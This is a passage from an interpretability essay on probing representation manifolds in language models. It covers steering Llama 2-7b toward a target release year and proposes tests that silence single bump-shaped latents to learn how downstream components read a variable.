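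Sarfati and colleagues point out that small steps along a probe direction can have almost no effect, while large ones break the model. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) fitted a three-dimensional curve to the release years of songs, films and books in Llama 2-7b. To steer the model to a year, he added that year's point on the curve, multiplied by 100, to the activation vector for the title. The model then gave years near the target more often, but success varied with the layer and the target year, and the effect was gone by layer 20. The model's ability to answer with a year hardly changed, except when he steered it towards the 1950s.

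Modell's edit adds a new year without removing the old one, so the vector contains two distant values at once. The large multiplier may be needed to outweigh the original year. The waves Llama uses for addition also had to be scaled to ten times their natural size to steer a sum. Such edits show that a direction can influence the answer, but they provide little evidence about how the network reads the variable at its usual strength.

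### The missing test

None of these experiments tests whether a reader responds to the removal of one bump independently of the rest of the curve. Such a test would start with a component whose role in reading the variable is already known and change one bump at a time by no more than its natural activation.

In the lookup table of pi's digits, silencing one bump distinguishes two kinds of reader. At a count of 60, the bumps centred at 52.5 and 67.5 are each half active. Their weights are 1 and 5, so the output is 3. If the bump at 52.5 is silenced, a reader that adds up separate contributions loses half of 1, and its output falls to 2.5. A reader that responds only to the vector's direction gives the same output as at a count of 67.5, because the remaining vector points towards 67.5, so its output rises to 5.

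This would distinguish a reader that computes a weighted sum from one that reads position. It would not show that the bumps are independent, because a linear readout of a curve in a few dimensions also gives a weighted sum. The next step would be to compare many readers. If each bump has its own direction, adding one should change the readers tuned to it but not the others. If ten bumps share six dimensions, readers tuned to other ranges must also change, because of the rank limit described earlier.

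Experimenters would also have to activate each bump-shaped latent at values of the variable where it is normally inactive, since silencing it there does nothing. If the latents form a basis, adding one should change the input to the component that reads them by the same amount at every value. Apart from normalisation, the weights and decoder directions already determine this change for the first weighted sum. Running the model would show whether the effect is still the same at every value after the nonlinearity and at the output.

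Line-breaking is a poor task for this test because shifts and comparisons don't need independent bumps. Llama's conversion of sums into months is more promising. If a table entry links 14 to February, it should be possible to damage that entry without affecting 13 and 15.
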